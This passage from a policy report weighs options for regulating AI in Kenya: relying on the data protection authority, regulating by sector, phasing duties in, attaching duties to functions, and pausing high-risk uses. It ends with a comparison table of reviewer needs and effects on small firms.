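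The advantage of using a data protection authority is that it already exists. Kenya's can hear complaints against private providers, and in February 2026 it ruled against a hospital, an insurer, a school and several digital lenders. Amnesty International Kenya's *Kenya's Digital Rights Journey Half-Year Scorecard* gave it an A-minus and put the compensation it had awarded at over KSh 30 million. If that sum covers all 184 orders, the average is about KSh 163,000 (roughly $1,260), a useful amount for someone with an ordinary income. Clyde & Co's *Health Data Protection in Kenya* (2026) treats this record as a reason for insurers to take their duties seriously.

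If one in twenty of the 2,071 complaints the office received in a year concerned an automated decision, four extra reviewers could probably handle them, though the reviewers would need new skills. Mercy King'Ori, a privacy specialist in Nairobi, told TechCabal that regulators have struggled most with capacity.

Data protection law also misses some harms. It does little for a farmer whose app misreads a maize disease, since the app may use no personal data. TechCabal supports the approach with an audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms that found bias against small businesses led by women. But Kenya's data protection act protects only individuals, not companies, so a woman whose registered company is refused a loan may have no claim unless the lender also scored her personally. South Africa's law covers companies too. Police exemptions would carry over into the new AI rules unless lawmakers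 removed them.

#### Act sector by sector

The case for regulating AI by sector is that the medical council already knows where the clinics are and the central bank already knows the lenders. Putting two AI specialists in each of four licensing bodies would take eight people, or fewer if the bodies shared a team. Small licensed firms would deal with an inspector they already know and would not have to register with a second regulator.

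The Rology case shows the danger of relying on licensing bodies that don't use their powers. A rival profession had to force the issue, and it had money for lawyers. Schoolchildren and job applicants have no such profession behind them. A short general law could give people the same basic rights in every sector and make one office responsible for the uses that nobody licenses.

#### Phase the duties in

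Vodacom, a South African phone company that part-owns Safaricom, published a policy paper with Bowmans in October 2026. *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they want African rules to be phased in and to reflect the continent's own economic conditions. Vodacom would be among the businesses that gain from a slower start. Safaricom, for instance, helped to build both the Kenyan police cameras and SHA's system.

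The EU's experience supports introducing the rules in stages, since it phased in its own Act and still had to postpone the hardest part. A country could begin with bans and a duty to tell people when AI is being used, then require assessments from the state and large companies, and bring in small firms last. The first year might need no reviewers, and the later start for small firms would address the Kenyan senators' main worry about start-ups.

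The later stages may never take effect. South Africa's data protection law took nearly eight years to become fully enforceable. If a stage begins only "when the regulator is ready", a reluctant government can delay it by keeping the regulator unready. Parliament should therefore write the dates into the Act and require a vote to move them, as the EU had to do to move its own.

#### Attach duties to the function

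This proposal would base duties on the task, so public and private operators would have the same obligations when they run face recognition in a public street or decide who gets hospital treatment. It is the most direct way to cover private policing, health care and schooling.

The High Court of Kenya has held that its judicial review orders can bind a private body that performs a public function or violates constitutional rights, rejecting an argument by Worldcoin's local agent that judicial review applied only to public bodies. Kenya's Bill of Rights also binds private persons as well as the state. A Kenyan law based on functions would therefore extend a principle that judges already accept, though other countries' constitutions may give it less support.

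Assessments burden small providers and the people who review them. If every private school and clinic had to submit the same assessment as a ministry, the 80 reviewers would be far too few. Lawmakers could keep the duty the same for everyone but vary the paperwork, asking a small school for a simple notice to parents and a school chain for a full assessment.

#### Pause high-risk uses

The clearest call for a pause in Kenya comes from three petitioners in Kerugoya, John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro. They asked the court to stop the government from deploying, authorising or operating high-risk systems in any sector while it heard their case. This differs from the idea of pausing AI only in sensitive sectors until safeguards exist. They also asked the court to make the government publish a draft national AI policy framework, as Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI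 framework certified urgent* reports. The request might have affected private firms by stopping the government from authorising their systems, but few firms need permission to use AI.

There is a good argument for a pause. It is much easier to check whether a system is running than whether it is fair, and under a pause the people who want the system have to show that it is safe. Some harms also can't be reversed, which is why a judge stopped the Maisha Namba in July 2024.

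A pause on "high-risk" AI would be hard to enforce in Kenya because Kenyan law doesn't define the term, so officials wouldn't know which systems to stop. A pause across health care would also stop tools such as AI Consult, whose users made fewer diagnostic errors, and would threaten the start-ups that sell them. Clinics using a chatbot on a phone would carry on. A pause on a short list of visible uses, such as live face recognition in public places, would avoid most of these problems. One or two officials could enforce it with help from the public, who can see the cameras but not the software behind them.

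#### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Reviewers needed (rough) | Reaches private providers? | Effect on small local firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the law now | 4 for a sample, 80 for every assessment | Yes, with gaps if it keeps the EU's list | Heavy if whole sectors are high-risk |
| Data protection law | About 4 extra | Yes, if they use personal data | Moderate, since many duties already apply |
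| Sector by sector | About 8 | Only if they need a licence | Light for those already inspected |
| Phased duties | None at first, then the same as the full law | Yes, but late | Lightest at the start |
| Duties by function | 4 for a sample, far more than 80 for every assessment | Yes, the most completely | Heavy unless the paperwork depends on size |
| Pause on a short list | 1 or 2 | Yes, where the use is visible | Severe for the few firms in that business |

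Most of these proposals need legislation, and Kenya's Parliament will have little time for a difficult bill before the August 2027 election. Regulators and ministries can start sooner by using licence and contract conditions. The medical council could ask about AI when clinics renew their licences, the central bank could do the same with lenders, and any ministry could add a clause on AI to its next tender.
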